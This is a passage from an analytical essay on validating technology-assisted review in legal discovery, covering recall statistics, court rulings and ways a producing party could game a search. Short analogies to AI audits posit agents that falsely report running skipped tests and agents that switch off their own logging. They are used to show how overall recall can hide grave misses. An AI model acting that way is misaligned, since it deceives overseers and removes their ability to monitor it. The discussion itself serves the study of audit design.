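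The 88% recall for generative AI isn't quite comparable with the 64%, because it measures what the tool flagged before further human review. Only 29% of those flags were right, compared with 39% for active learning, so many legal teams would have people check them. If reviewers kept 85% of the responsive documents the tool flagged, recall would fall from 88% to 75%. Human review can also discard correct flags in an AI audit, and a sample of unflagged transcripts wouldn't reveal the loss.

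Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, also questions the labels. After the blind review, the Redgrave authors showed their expert the AI's reasoning for 151 documents that it had flagged and he had rejected. He changed 10 to responsive and six to borderline. Keeling presents this as the AI helping an expert find documents he had missed. Cameron replies that if the changes were right, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, and that nobody knows whether they were right. The AI may have persuaded him to change correct labels. No second expert checked the changes, and the study didn't test whether the AI could also persuade him to reject documents he had marked responsive.

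Cameron adds that the study tested only yes-or-no labels. Generative AI tools also write summaries and chronologies, which have no answer key. An audit tool that writes an account of a model's behaviour would be hard to validate for the same reason, although an ordinary recall test could check its individual flags.

### Labels from outside the process

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, who also produced the Irish study, make a more general argument in a second paper on the same litigation, *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024). They write that a recall estimate is meaningful only if its reference labels are independent of the process under test. In litigation, the same reviewers' decisions often train the software, determine when the review stops, and then help to grade the result.

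Suppose a review team decides early that complaints sent by text message aren't relevant. The software learns to rank them low, and the review stops once the team rejects nearly every document the software shows them. The same people then read a sample of the discarded documents and find none they consider relevant. By their own labels, recall is close to 100%, even if another lawyer would judge the text messages relevant.

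Cormack and colleagues propose building blind labelling into the review itself, so that the same independent labels can be used to score both TAR and manual review, and either could score higher. By their standard, the Redgrave paper could fairly score the AI against its expert's blind labels, but not against the 10 labels he changed after reading the AI's arguments.

Independent labels can also inflate the number of misses when relevant documents are rare. If an expert mistakenly marked 2% of irrelevant documents as responsive, this would add almost 80,000 false misses to a discard pile of 4 million, as many misses as Forrest estimates for the entire pile in his example. It makes sense for a second person to check the apparent misses before anyone extrapolates from them to the whole pile, ideally with other documents mixed in so that the check is also blind.

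### What the judges ordered

The first case combined lawsuits by passengers who say Uber drivers sexually assaulted them. In *Pretrial Order No. 9*, dated 15 March 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California settled most of the arguments over how Uber would search its files. Grossman was now on the producing party's side, as Uber's expert.

Uber was allowed to apply keywords before TAR, and it didn't have to train the software on a set of documents labelled with input from the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs won two points that made the result easier to check. First, Uber could pause for validation only after at least two consecutive batches of the highest-ranked documents, at least 1,000 documents in total, contained 10% or fewer responsive ones. Second, Uber had offered to disclose only recall and prevalence, but it also had to disclose the numbers behind its recall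 estimate, which let the plaintiffs redo the calculation and work out a confidence interval.

According to Forrest, who advised the plaintiffs, the court also rejected a proposal from Uber to use an elusion sample alone. He says it required the three Broiler Chicken samples instead and cites a filing of 3 May 2024. (His article gives the docket number of the Insulin Pricing case for this ruling. The Uber case is No. 23-md-3084.)

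The second case, *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation*, produced a clearer ruling on the same question. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* describes five disagreements between the plaintiffs and Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh decided them on 11 April 2025.

The plaintiffs wanted validation samples drawn from all documents subject to TAR. Express Scripts proposed an elusion set that excluded documents that had gone through quality-control review. Singh was reluctant to impose one side's metrics on the other, but she concluded that Express Scripts hadn't shown that its method was reasonable and that the method might produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". She ordered the company to follow Broiler Chicken and sample the whole collection.

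Express Scripts did better on the other four points. It wanted to be able to train the software only on quality-checked labels towards the end of the review. Singh allowed this, provided it used all reviewers' labels for most of the review and gave the plaintiffs notice before any change. If they objected, it had to wait for a ruling. The plaintiffs asked for a fixed stopping point, like Uber's 10% rule, but Singh preferred to let the parties settle this as the review progressed. They also asked for a recall target of 70% to 80% or higher, and Singh accepted the company's commitment to aim for at least 70%.

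Express Scripts agreed to hand over the responsive, non-privileged validation documents, but the parties still disagreed about whether it had to say which group each came from. The plaintiffs could use that information to tell whether a person or the software had missed a document, and so whether to ask for better instructions or more training. Singh thought it was too early to require this disclosure, because the TAR process hadn't started and nobody knew how many documents the samples would turn up.

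### Cost and control

Both courts gave producing parties considerable freedom in how they searched, and there are decent reasons for that. A company knows its own files, pays for the search and has to answer for it. Uber wanted its protocol to include a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the party holding the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. The California court declined to include it, but Singh accepted much the same premise a year later.

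Uber also objected when the plaintiffs asked to relabel its validation sample themselves and to discuss further work if recall fell below 80%. It argued that this would give them too much access to its search and say in it, and that no TAR method was likely to meet their benchmarks. The objection to the 80% benchmark has some merit, since careful experts often disagree with each other by more than that benchmark allows.

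Producing parties can also appeal to proportionality, the rule that the burden of a search shouldn't outweigh its benefit. In the same litigation, the plaintiffs wanted Uber to develop a program, based on a prototype from Forrest's firm, to retrieve old versions of documents linked in emails. Cisneros (2024) refused in *Order Resolving Outstanding ESI Protocol Disputes* because nobody had shown that the program would work, but she let the plaintiffs choose up to 200 links for Uber to trace.

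This argument is much weaker against a stratified sample. O'Halloran and colleagues estimate that an average reviewer gets through about 300 documents a day. At that pace, the original review of a million documents in Forrest's example would take more than 3,300 working days, and the 1,000 documents that the stratified test adds to an elusion test would take three or four. Even at an expert's higher rate, those extra days would cost far less than the original review. A producing party probably has more to fear from a low score, which could mean months of extra review, than from the cost of the test.

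A judge weighed some of these concerns in a separate case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, on 2 July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber's reviewers were marking only about 10% of documents responsive. Uber attributed the low rate to its broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were too strict. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson saw no way to settle this without data, so he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first training set. But he refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was 11 days away.

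When reviewers accept only 10% of the documents they review, even a small error rate can greatly reduce recall. For every 10 documents they accept, they reject 90. If 5% of those rejections are wrong, they miss 4.5 responsive documents for every 10 they find, and recall can't exceed 69% even if the discard pile contains no responsive documents.

Defendants in another case argued that the federal rule requiring a reasonable search doesn't require any particular validation. Judge John Bates rejected that argument on 10 July 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026). He wrote that without some form of validation, "discovery would be a black box". He allowed TAR only if the parties agreed on a protocol in advance.

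### The Zelis agreement

The most recent of these disputes ended without a ruling. In *In re Zelis Repricing Antitrust Litigation*, medical providers are suing Zelis, a company that reprices medical claims, and several large health insurers. In their *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 6 July, the two sides asked the court to decide whether a party could use the older kind of TAR, which has a separate training phase, and how to validate both the search terms and TAR. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts set a hearing for 23 July in its *Scheduling Order* (2026). On 20 July, the parties announced in a *Joint Progress Report* (2026) that they had reached agreement and asked the judge to sign their protocol.

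They had settled on a smaller version of the Broiler Chicken test, with blind samples of 400 documents marked responsive, 400 that people rejected and 1,200 that nobody read. In the Broiler Chicken worked example, these sizes would cut the reading by a third and widen the margin of error on recall from about 4 percentage points to 5. That seems a sensible response to complaints about cost.

The producing party must disclose the estimate for each pile and identify the responsive documents it missed, but it doesn't have to say which pile each document came from. So the other side will know roughly how many documents reviewers wrongly rejected, but not which ones.

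If recall is at least 70%, the review is presumed adequate, though the parties also agreed to consider how important the missed documents are. If recall is lower, the party does more review and takes another sample, so it could still pass by luck on a later attempt.

As in Broiler Chicken, the samples cover only documents that matched the search terms. The TAR protocol requires the parties to discuss new terms if documents show that the old ones are failing, but it doesn't require anyone to sample the documents that the terms excluded.

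The parties were still arguing about those terms on 7 August. In the *Joint Status Report and Proposed Agenda* (2026), the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' latest list matched nearly every document in the collections they had tested. They said they couldn't proceed with most of their review until the two sides agreed.

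## How overall figures can mislead: Epic v. Apple and the airline antitrust case

Recall is an average over all the responsive documents, so a search can have high recall overall but low recall for one kind of document. This can happen even if the two sides agree on their search terms and the review passes a blind test of every pile. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, raised this problem in 2020 in its antitrust case against Apple.

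### 2.2 million versions of one email

Apple had by then handed over about 3.8 million documents. According to Epic, 2.2 million of them were versions of a single automatic email from iTunes Content Manager, a service that seemed to send brief notices when iTunes content changed. Epic argued that these emails had no discernible value in the case, even if technically responsive, and that counting them would make the validation test meaningless. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano recount in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022) that Epic calculated Apple could exceed 75% recall overall while finding only 57% of the other responsive documents.

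Epic said this followed from "a reasonable set of assumptions", and assumptions that lead to it are easy to find. Suppose Apple found all the automatic emails, and the other 1.6 million documents it delivered were all responsive. If those 1.6 million were 57% of all the responsive documents other than automatic emails, there were about 2.8 million such documents.

| | Responsive | Found | Recall |
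|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emails | 2,200,000 | 2,200,000 | 100% |
| Everything else | 2,807,000 | 1,600,000 | 57% |
| Total | 5,007,000 | 3,800,000 | 76% |

Overall recall is the average of each group's recall, weighted by the group's share of the responsive documents. Here emails make up 44% of the responsive documents, so overall recall is 0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 57%, or 76%. Apple would pass a 75% test with 1.2 million responsive documents still missing.

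Blind sampling wouldn't help. In a Broiler Chicken test, about 290 of the 500 documents sampled from Apple's production would be iTunes notices, which the expert would correctly mark responsive. The formula would also be correct, but only the other 210 or so documents would provide any information about the rest of the production.

A producing party in Apple's position could reasonably object that recall counts all responsive documents, regardless of their value, and that a requesting party allowed to exclude documents it considers worthless will soon want to exclude more. The objection is weaker here because anyone can identify the iTunes notices by sender, without judging their value.

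According to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Epic filed the letter on 2 December 2020, with about ten weeks left to gather evidence. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson held a hearing on 9 December, gave the parties guidance and told them to try again to agree. They filed a joint protocol on 14 December and he signed it the next day, so he never had to rule on Epic's complaint.

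In an online list of court protocols, Guha and colleagues write that the final order excluded from validation any document that made up more than 2% of the set. In their article, they write instead that the parties had already agreed to a 2% rule before Epic complained. The first account seems more likely, since Epic asked in its letter for a provision to exclude bulk emails.

In the example above, the rule would cut Apple's score from 76% to 57%. But it affects only very large groups. If the 2% applies to the 3.8 million documents produced, a group of 70,000 near-identical notices would still count, and 20 such groups would make up 37% of the production.

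### The airline case

The overall figures in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* were also misleading, mostly about precision. The parties had agreed on a minimum recall of 75%. According to Guha and colleagues, who cite a 2018 opinion in the case, the reported results were 85% recall and 58% precision on a control set, a sample that people label to test the software. The plaintiffs then received 3.5 million documents, of which only 16.7% were responsive.

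That is about 585,000 responsive documents. At 58% precision, a production containing that many would have totaled about one million documents, so the plaintiffs received about 2.5 million more than the reported figure implied. At 300 documents a day, one reviewer would need more than 8,000 working days to read the extra ones. The plaintiffs asked the court for more time.

Chance can't explain a gap of 41 percentage points. Even if the software had flagged only 50 documents in the control set, the margin of error on 58% would be about 14 points. The reported precision didn't apply to the documents that the plaintiffs received. The producing side could have discovered this by reading 200 random documents from the delivery before sending it. It would have found about 33 responsive documents instead of the 116 expected at 58% precision.

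Guha and colleagues compare the airline case to what they call a modern "document dump", in which a company tells its reviewers to mark even marginally related documents as responsive. The software learns to retrieve more of the same, so recall looks high while the few documents that matter are hidden among the rest or never retrieved. The comparison seems too loose to carry much weight, because most of the surplus documents in the airline case weren't responsive at all, and nothing in these figures shows that important ones were missing. In fact, handing over far too many documents is a fairly reliable way to get high recall.

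The case is better evidence that a validation figure can be badly wrong without anyone noticing until the documents arrive. The plaintiffs could see the low precision from the documents they received, but they couldn't have seen low recall that way.

### Six weaknesses

Epic's complaint is one example in a longer list by Guha and colleagues, who work in law and computer science at Stanford. They borrowed the computer security method of asking how someone could sabotage a system before anyone does. Their running example is a patent case in which Qualcomm held back emails that weakened its patent claim. The emails came from the mailing list of the JVT, a group that had developed a video standard. Guha and colleagues ask how a company in that position could use TAR to hide such emails, and they describe six weaknesses.

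One is the choice of training examples. If the lawyers' first examples include no emails from the mailing list, the software may never learn to recognise them. A company could also make 1,000 backup copies of each irrelevant email that mentions the JVT. The software would then learn to treat "JVT" as a sign of irrelevance, even from a random training sample.

Problems with the text can also cause errors. Software that reads scanned pages can drop a line from a badly compressed image, and a small typo can lead an algorithm to misjudge a document that a person would understand. Some systems keep only the 20,000 most common words, so the algorithm receives a rare name such as "JVT" as "unknown". Misconduct of this kind would be hard to prove, since leaving out rare words is often a sensible design choice.

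An overall score can also mislead when a party trains one model to answer several requests. Suppose 100,000 documents concern patent filings and 21 concern the JVT. The JVT documents are about 0.02% of the responsive ones, so the software can score very well while missing them all. Machine-learning researchers call this hidden stratification. They have found it in chest X-ray software that often failed on patients without a chest drain because it relied on the drain as a clue.

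A party could also exploit the stopping point. If it stops at 75% recall, it leaves out a quarter of the responsive documents, and it could try to make sure the awkward ones are among them. Companies that are often in court keep labelled documents from old cases. They can use these to learn which settings fail on, say, short internal messages, and then choose those settings. Public benchmarks contain few such messages, so the other side may have no way of knowing that the settings fail on them.

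The remaining weakness is the overall figure, which can hide the effects of all the other weaknesses. In one example, a search does well on technical reports but badly on emails, which are short and full of abbreviations and spelling mistakes.

| | Responsive | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 800 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Emails | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

A party could truthfully report 75% overall recall and say nothing about the emails, where people are more likely to have written candidly. The effect is more extreme for the 21 JVT documents. Losing all of them would lower overall recall by 0.02 percentage points, which no sample could detect.

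The catalogue describes possible abuses, but Guha and colleagues say there is too little data to tell how common they are, and they think the danger is smaller than people expect. Courts can already punish anyone who alters documents or poisons the training data. Many attempts would also only partly succeed. In the Qualcomm case, the opposing party, Broadcom, uncovered the problem through search terms and by questioning witnesses. In a later chapter, *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano still support the use of TAR, with closer supervision, although they admit that their remedies aren't foolproof.

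They worry more about conduct that breaks no rule. A party may combine its requests, stop early and report only overall recall, and a court would probably have no grounds to punish it. A party can also do any of these things through carelessness, and the missing documents are just as hard to detect.

### A simulation with one document to find

A small simulation tested the stopping problem. Two documents related to the JVT, an email chain and a set of meeting notes, were hidden among 1,329 irrelevant ones from a Linux mailing list and an online forum for programmers. The software was given the email chain as its example and had to find the notes. It used simple active learning, in which the software picks documents for a person to label, often those it is least sure about. When training stops, the model classifies the rest.

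The software selected one document at a time. It classified the meeting notes as irrelevant with high confidence until about the 400th round, when it selected them. Anyone who had stopped before then would have missed the only relevant document.

An ordinary elusion test probably would have missed the notes. After 300 rounds, about 1,030 documents would remain unread, and a random sample of 200 of them would have less than a one-in-five chance of including the notes.

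This is more an illustration than a test, because it involves one target, one small collection and a very simple model, and the paper warns that other systems may behave differently. Someone reading the documents in random order would need about 665 on average to find the notes, so 400 is better than chance, but not by enough to make the tool very useful.

Guha and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from simulations by Cormack and Grossman (2015), who found that continuous active learning efficiently reached high recall on every facet of a topic that had several. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different methods. In simple active learning, if the trained model misses a kind of relevant document, the results miss it too. In continuous active learning, people keep reading the top-ranked documents, and once they have worked through the common kind, rarer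 kinds have a better chance of reaching the top.

That advantage presumably depends on continuing the review for long enough. A team that stops when overall recall reaches 75% may stop while the software is still working through the common kind of document. Cormack and Grossman were also testing their own method. Guha and colleagues want trials on more collections, more algorithms and requests of different sizes before anyone concludes that TAR is free of the problem, which seems right. Until then, the 2015 result is a good reason to prefer continuous active learning, but a court can't use it to determine whether a particular review covered every subject.

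### Recall for each slice

The most direct remedy is to report recall separately for each part, or slice, of the collection. In the example of reports and emails, the party would have to disclose 87.5% and 25% as well as the overall 75%. Guha and colleagues suggest slicing by document type or by request. If nobody knows in advance which groups matter, software can sort similar documents into clusters, and the party can report recall for each cluster without revealing its contents. Guha and colleagues prefer better measures of this kind to more disclosure about how a party trained its software.

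Twenty-one JVT emails among 100,000 patent documents may not form their own cluster, and if they end up in a large one, that cluster's average will hide them too.

The greater difficulty is how many documents reviewers must read to estimate recall for each document type. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 16,000 responsive reports and 4,000 responsive emails, and the search again finds 87.5% of the reports and 25% of the emails. A random sample of 5,000 documents would contain about 100 responsive ones, enough to estimate overall recall to within about 8 percentage points, but only about 20 of them would be emails. If the search had found 5 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for email recall would run from about 9% to 49%.

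An equally precise figure for emails would require about 100 responsive emails, and finding that many would take a random sample of 25,000 documents. Sampling emails directly would require less review, since a computer can separate them from reports before anyone reads them. If 2% of emails are responsive, 5,000 emails would be enough. Even in this favourable case, measuring one slice takes as much review as measuring the whole collection did. Testing ten slices, with 3,000 documents for each as in Broiler Chicken, would take an average reviewer about 100 working days.

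A rough estimate may be enough, however. An interval of 9% to 49% is very wide, but all of it is far below 75%, which would justify another look at the emails. Slices are most useful for catching failures of this size. They are much less useful for showing that a small slice is fine, and Guha and colleagues accept that measuring recall is not feasible for very small groups.

The parties should also choose the slices before they see any results. Otherwise a producing party could pick slices that make its search look good, and a requesting party could keep dividing the collection until some slice looked bad. With 20 slices and 95% intervals, about one interval will miss the true value by chance.

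Some courts have already approved samples divided into more groups than the one in Broiler Chicken. The protocol in the Valsartan litigation, over blood-pressure drugs, used a validation sample of 5,000 documents from six or more groups, according to the list kept by Guha and colleagues. But the parties defined the groups partly by how the review had treated the documents, such as whether anyone had read them, so the results might not reveal a weakness on one subject.

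A check that takes less work is to sort the missed documents already identified in a validation sample by type. In the example of 1,000 reports and emails, emails make up 50 of the 750 documents found (7%) but 150 of the 250 missed (60%). Even 20 missed documents would probably be enough to show this pattern, and the expert has already read them.

### Mild faults and grave ones

The same thing could happen in an AI audit. Suppose a lab's agents misbehave in 1,000 transcripts. In 950 of them, an agent says it ran a test that it had skipped. In the other 50, which are more serious, an agent switches off the logging that would have recorded its actions. An audit tool finds 900 of the milder cases and 5 of the serious ones. Its overall recall is 90.5%, but its recall for the serious cases is 10%.

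A second tool finds 650 of the mild cases and 45 of the grave ones. Its overall recall is 69.5%, so it would rank below the first tool on that figure alone, although most safety teams would surely prefer it. A developer who kept adjusting a tool to raise overall recall would tend to end up with something like the first one, because mild cases make up 95% of the total.

Breaking the results down by severity would show the difference, but it is harder than breaking them down by document type. A computer can tell an email from a report, but someone has to read an unflagged transcript to know whether it is a grave case. The lab therefore can't just draw a larger sample from the grave cases, and rare cases need large samples anyway. It can still sort the misses by severity. The first tool missed 50 mild cases and 45 grave ones, so a random sample of 20 misses would contain, on average, nine or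 ten in which an agent had switched off its logging.

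## Who gets to see the validation: litigants and merger regulators

Sorting missed documents by type requires reading them, and in a lawsuit the producing party holds them all. The requesting party may ask to see four things. The first is the training documents, which lawyers labelled to teach the software, including those they labelled irrelevant. The second is the process, meaning how the search ran, such as which filters came first, what instructions the reviewers had and when the search stopped. The third is the validation statistics, which are the sample sizes, the counts and the recall estimate. The fourth is the sampled documents behind those statistics, which the requesting party could relabel.

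Lawyers tend to argue about all four as "transparency", but they differ a good deal in how much private information they expose and how much they let an outsider check. A recall figure exposes nobody's private business, but an outsider can't check it. A random sample of rejected documents is the most direct way for an outsider to find responsive ones that the reviewers missed, though it might include a note about an employee's illness.

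### Full access, by agreement

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) appears to be the first court opinion to accept TAR, and the requesting side got to see almost everything. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL wanted to use TAR on about three million emails, and Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved the plan.

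MSL's lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 emails, plus others they found with keywords, some supplied by the plaintiffs. They would then go through seven rounds of training, labelling at least 500 of the software's suggestions in each. They could stop early if a round changed the number of emails predicted to be relevant by less than 5% and turned up no new highly relevant ones. Finally, they would read another 2,399 random emails from the discard pile. At every step, MSL had to show the plaintiffs all the non-privileged emails its lawyers had read, relevant or not, along with their labels. The plaintiffs could dispute the labels but had to return the irrelevant emails afterwards.

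MSL's lawyers knew that the final sample came from the discard pile, but the plaintiffs could read it too. Under the Broiler Chicken order, six years later, the reviewer doesn't know which pile a document came from, but the requesting side never sees the documents from the rejected piles that the reviewer also rejects. Both arrangements protect against a reviewer who favours one pile, but only the first also protects against one who reads the requests too narrowly throughout.

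The plaintiffs objected that nobody had said how many relevant emails the final sample could contain before the search counted as a failure. Peck thought this could wait, because a single "smoking gun" would matter more than several emails that added nothing. He was probably right that content mattered, but the plaintiffs had good reason to want a limit on the number. MSL had proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked emails, a limit that Peck refused to approve in advance. If 24 of the 2,399 discarded emails in the sample (1%) had been relevant, about 30,000 relevant emails would have remained unread. Recall could then have been no higher than 57%, even if all 40,000 were relevant. Without a threshold set beforehand, the parties would have argued over whether that result was acceptable when they already knew which side it helped.

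Peck gave MSL's openness as one of five reasons for approving the plan. He later wrote that MSL had volunteered it, which is a little generous. At a hearing in December 2011, he had told MSL that if it used predictive coding (an older name for TAR), it would have to hand over its training documents, including those it had marked non-responsive.

In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, Peck (2015) approved an agreement between two mining companies that went further in some respects. Each company would name its software and its technical expert, and report recall and precision with margins of error. It would also show the other company all the non-privileged documents in its training sets and in its control set, the random sample used to measure the software's performance. A company that used search terms to shrink its collection first had to read a random sample of the documents the terms excluded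 and hand over any that were responsive. The Broiler Chicken test doesn't cover documents excluded by keywords.

From the final sample of the discard pile, however, each company had to hand over only the documents it considered responsive. Its opponent could check the control set for overly strict labels, but couldn't check the rejections in the final sample, where each document may represent hundreds of unread ones.

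Guha and colleagues point out that both companies had to search their own files, so their incentives were symmetrical. Each could expect to receive about as much as it gave. An employee suing a company, or a patient suing the maker of an implant, has few documents to offer in exchange.

### What judges declined to order

Requesting parties have had less success without an agreement. In *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, 2013), the plaintiffs wanted to know which documents Biomet had used to train its software. Biomet said it had already handed over all the relevant ones but wouldn't identify them. The plaintiffs argued they couldn't suggest sensible search terms without knowing what the search already covered.

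Judge Robert Miller refused the request. The federal rule on discovery lets a party find out that relevant documents exist and where they are, and the plaintiffs already had these documents. They wanted to know how Biomet had used them, and Miller found no rule that covered this. He thought it self-evident that they had no right to the irrelevant training documents. But he called Biomet's position "troubling" because the company hadn't suggested any way disclosure would harm it, and he urged it to reconsider.

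Biomet had used keywords and removed duplicates to cut 19.5 million documents to 2.9 million before it applied TAR. In an earlier order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana noted that Biomet had produced 2.5 million documents and that the plaintiffs expected closer to 10 million. The training documents couldn't have shown which side was right. A sample of the documents the keywords excluded would have been much more useful.

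In *Hyles v. City of New York*, which Peck (2016) decided, a city employee who alleged discrimination wanted the City to use TAR instead of keywords. Peck agreed that TAR was generally better and said he would have liked the City to use it, but he wouldn't force it to. He relied on the same Sedona Conference principle that Uber later invoked. If the employee later showed that the City's production was deficient, the City might have to search again.

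The City refused partly because it thought the two sides, given their history, would never work together on a set of training documents. The expected fight contributed to its choice of the method that the judge considered worse.

In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (Kim, 2020), women alleged that the city's fire department had discriminated against them. According to Proskauer's *Use of Technology Assisted Review Finds Support in Northern District of Illinois*, agreed search terms had picked out 192,000 emails, which the City wanted to review with an active learning tool. In their *Plaintiffs' Motion for Compliance with the Court-Ordered ESI Protocol* (2020), the women asked the court to enforce its earlier order on searching or else impose a protocol for technology-assisted review (TAR).

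Kim denied the motion, and eDiscovery Today's *Court Denies Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* (2020) quotes the main reasons. The plaintiffs' demand for a say in the review protocol and validation process had "no foothold in the federal rules governing discovery". Running TAR on the whole collection, instead of on the emails that matched the search terms, would also be wasteful after nearly a year of litigation over how to search it.

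The City had at least been open about its plan. Innovative Driven's *New TAR Case Affirms Sedona Principle Six, Approves Search Term Pre-Culling* reports that Kim acknowledged the importance of disclosing the use of TAR, the name of the tool and the general nature of the validation. This transparency is limited, because an opponent who knows that a test will take place still doesn't know its result.

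After these refusals, the requesting party can return to court with evidence that something is missing, but most of that evidence is in files only its opponent can read. Guha and colleagues cite a 2021 ruling that allows "discovery on discovery" only by agreement or on specific, tangible evidence of a material failure. The requesting party occasionally gets such evidence when a witness mentions a missing email or another company has a copy. Otherwise, it is less likely to get permission to investigate a search when the failures are harder to detect.

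### A private look for the judge

In *Winfield v. City of New York* (Parker, 2017), three African-American New Yorkers challenged a policy that reserved half the homes in some affordable-housing lotteries for people who already lived nearby. They believed that the City's reviewers were marking too many documents non-responsive and had trained the software to do the same. As evidence, they cited two documents that they argued were responsive. The City had withheld both as non-responsive, but a technical error left their text readable.

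Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker ordered the City to describe its TAR process and its reviewers' training in a letter that only she would read. The City objected that this was lawyers' work product but complied. She also asked it to justify a sample of 80 documents that it had withheld as privileged. The City promptly dropped the claim for 51 of them, producing 36 and withholding the other 15 as non-responsive. It kept its original claim for only 20. These figures concern privilege, not responsiveness, but they give some reason to doubt the labelling.

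Parker nevertheless found nothing inherently defective in the TAR process and attributed the plaintiffs' examples to human error. Cuthbertson Law's *Southern District Upholds City's Use of Technology Assisted Review* reports that the City's private account of its validation supported this conclusion. According to eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Court Disagrees with Plaintiff's Contentions that Defendant's TAR Process is Defective*, Parker denied the plaintiffs' request for information about the process. But she ordered the City to hand over certain disputed documents and a random sample of 300 or 400 documents (accounts differ) that it had marked non-responsive. Only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could read the sample. Her reasons for ordering it were the human errors, the low share of documents that TAR had classed as responsive, and the value of greater transparency.

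A sample of 400 documents can reveal a lot. The City had read about 100,000 documents and produced about 12,500, so it had withheld roughly 87,500. If 5% of those were responsive, the sample would contain about 20 of them. That would suggest the City had wrongly rejected about 4,400 documents and that recall was at most 74%, before counting anything the software had missed. The City's review had cost about $3.50 a document, so reading the sample would cost around $1,400, while the City estimated that the extra search terms the plaintiffs wanted would cost $248,000.

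A judge who inspects a process in private hears only one side's explanation. Parker could tell whether the City's account made sense, but she had no opposing expert to raise questions such as whether the validation had skipped the documents that human reviewers read and rejected. Giving the plaintiffs a sample partly made up for this.

The requesting parties in these cases ended up with very different things. (The table leaves out Hyles, which was about the choice of method.)

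| Case | Training documents | Process | Validation statistics | Sampled documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva Moore | All non-privileged | Full protocol | Yes | All non-privileged |
| Biomet | Refused | Refused | Not in dispute | Not in dispute |
| Rio Tinto | All non-privileged | Software, expert, filters | Yes | All non-privileged in the control set, only responsive ones in the final sample |
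| Winfield | Not ordered | Judge only | Judge only | 300 or 400 rejected documents |
| Livingston | Not ordered | Name of tool, general description | General description of the test | Not ordered |

Other judges have been willing to order more disclosure. Peck mentions a 2012 case in which Judge Cote gave the plaintiff full access to the non-privileged training documents. In a dispute between Bridgestone and IBM, the judge expected "full openness", and the parties later told him that some training documents listed as non-responsive were responsive. Disclosing training documents can therefore reveal mistakes, though nobody reported how much difference these mistakes made.

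### Strategy, privacy and who knows the files

The work-product rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, so that opponents can't take advantage of their thinking. Some commentators think it covers training documents, because a lawyer's choice of examples may reveal what the lawyer considers important. Bays and Hazam (2016), in *Technology-Assisted Review*, reply that training documents reveal no more strategy than search terms, which courts already expect parties to disclose. Both represent plaintiffs, so they have an interest in this answer, but the comparison seems fair.

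The objection is stronger for the instructions given to reviewers, because they may explain which facts would hurt the client. It is very weak for a random sample, because a computer picks the documents and the selection can't reveal anyone's strategy. The labels show only which documents the lawyers considered responsive, and the other side expects to receive those anyway.

The objection about irrelevant documents is harder to answer. Discovery covers relevant material, and a company that could keep its other files private under manual review shouldn't lose that protection by using software. Guha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Dana Remus, who warns that irrelevant files may reveal misconduct, embarrass an employee or help the requesting party with an unrelated lawsuit. Some of these harms would affect employees who have nothing to do with the case.

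Bays and Hazam suggest letting only lawyers see such documents, forbidding any other use of them, and listing the most sensitive ones instead of handing them over. They add that courts already accept some disclosure of irrelevant material, such as whole email chains in which only one message matters. These safeguards work better against leaks than against new lawsuits, because a lawyer who has read a damaging document can't forget it. Keeping the sample small probably gives more protection. Even a sample of 400 documents would have been less than 0.5% of those the City withheld in Winfield.

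Producing parties also rely on the Sedona principle that they know their own files best. This is a good reason to let them choose the search method, but not to let them grade the result unsupervised, because someone who knows where the awkward documents are can avoid them. The premise isn't always true either. Peck observed that a company's lawyers often don't know the vocabulary its employees use.

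The argument for disclosure starts from the fact that, in discovery, the producing party searches its own files on behalf of its opponent. Guha and colleagues treat this as a moral hazard problem, because if the search misses a damaging document, the requesting party bears the whole loss and the producing party may benefit. Errors will therefore tend to favour the producing party even if nobody cheats, since people have less reason to track down a mistake that helps them. Guha and colleagues conclude that validation should prioritise missed documents over false alarms.

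Missed documents are also the errors that the other side can't see. Families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims complained in a lawsuit that the gun maker Remington had sent them more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 pictures of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socialising. The families could see that problem as soon as they opened the files, but the files would have looked normal if Remington had instead left out 15,000 relevant emails.

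An AI lab that audits its own models has a milder version of the same incentive, because a fault that nobody finds doesn't delay a release. The incentive is milder because the lab would suffer from some of the faults that its audit tool missed, so it also has an interest in finding them.

Requesting parties have bad incentives too. They can demand disclosure to drive up costs or fish for secrets, and defence lawyers complain that they do. Even Bays and Hazam concede that if the requesting side took an equal part in every step, small disputes could use up everything TAR saves. In Rio Tinto, Peck warned that holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review would discourage parties from using it. The City's refusal to use TAR in Hyles suggests that this happens. But validating every method the same way, as the Broiler Chicken order does, removes that deterrent without dropping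 validation.

### Whether results can replace process

In Rio Tinto, Peck left open whether a party had to disclose its training documents, but he suggested that requesting parties could instead check a search by looking at a recall estimate, gaps in what they received, and samples of the documents classified as non-responsive. He cited Grossman and Cormack, who had written that disclosure of the training set "offers false comfort".

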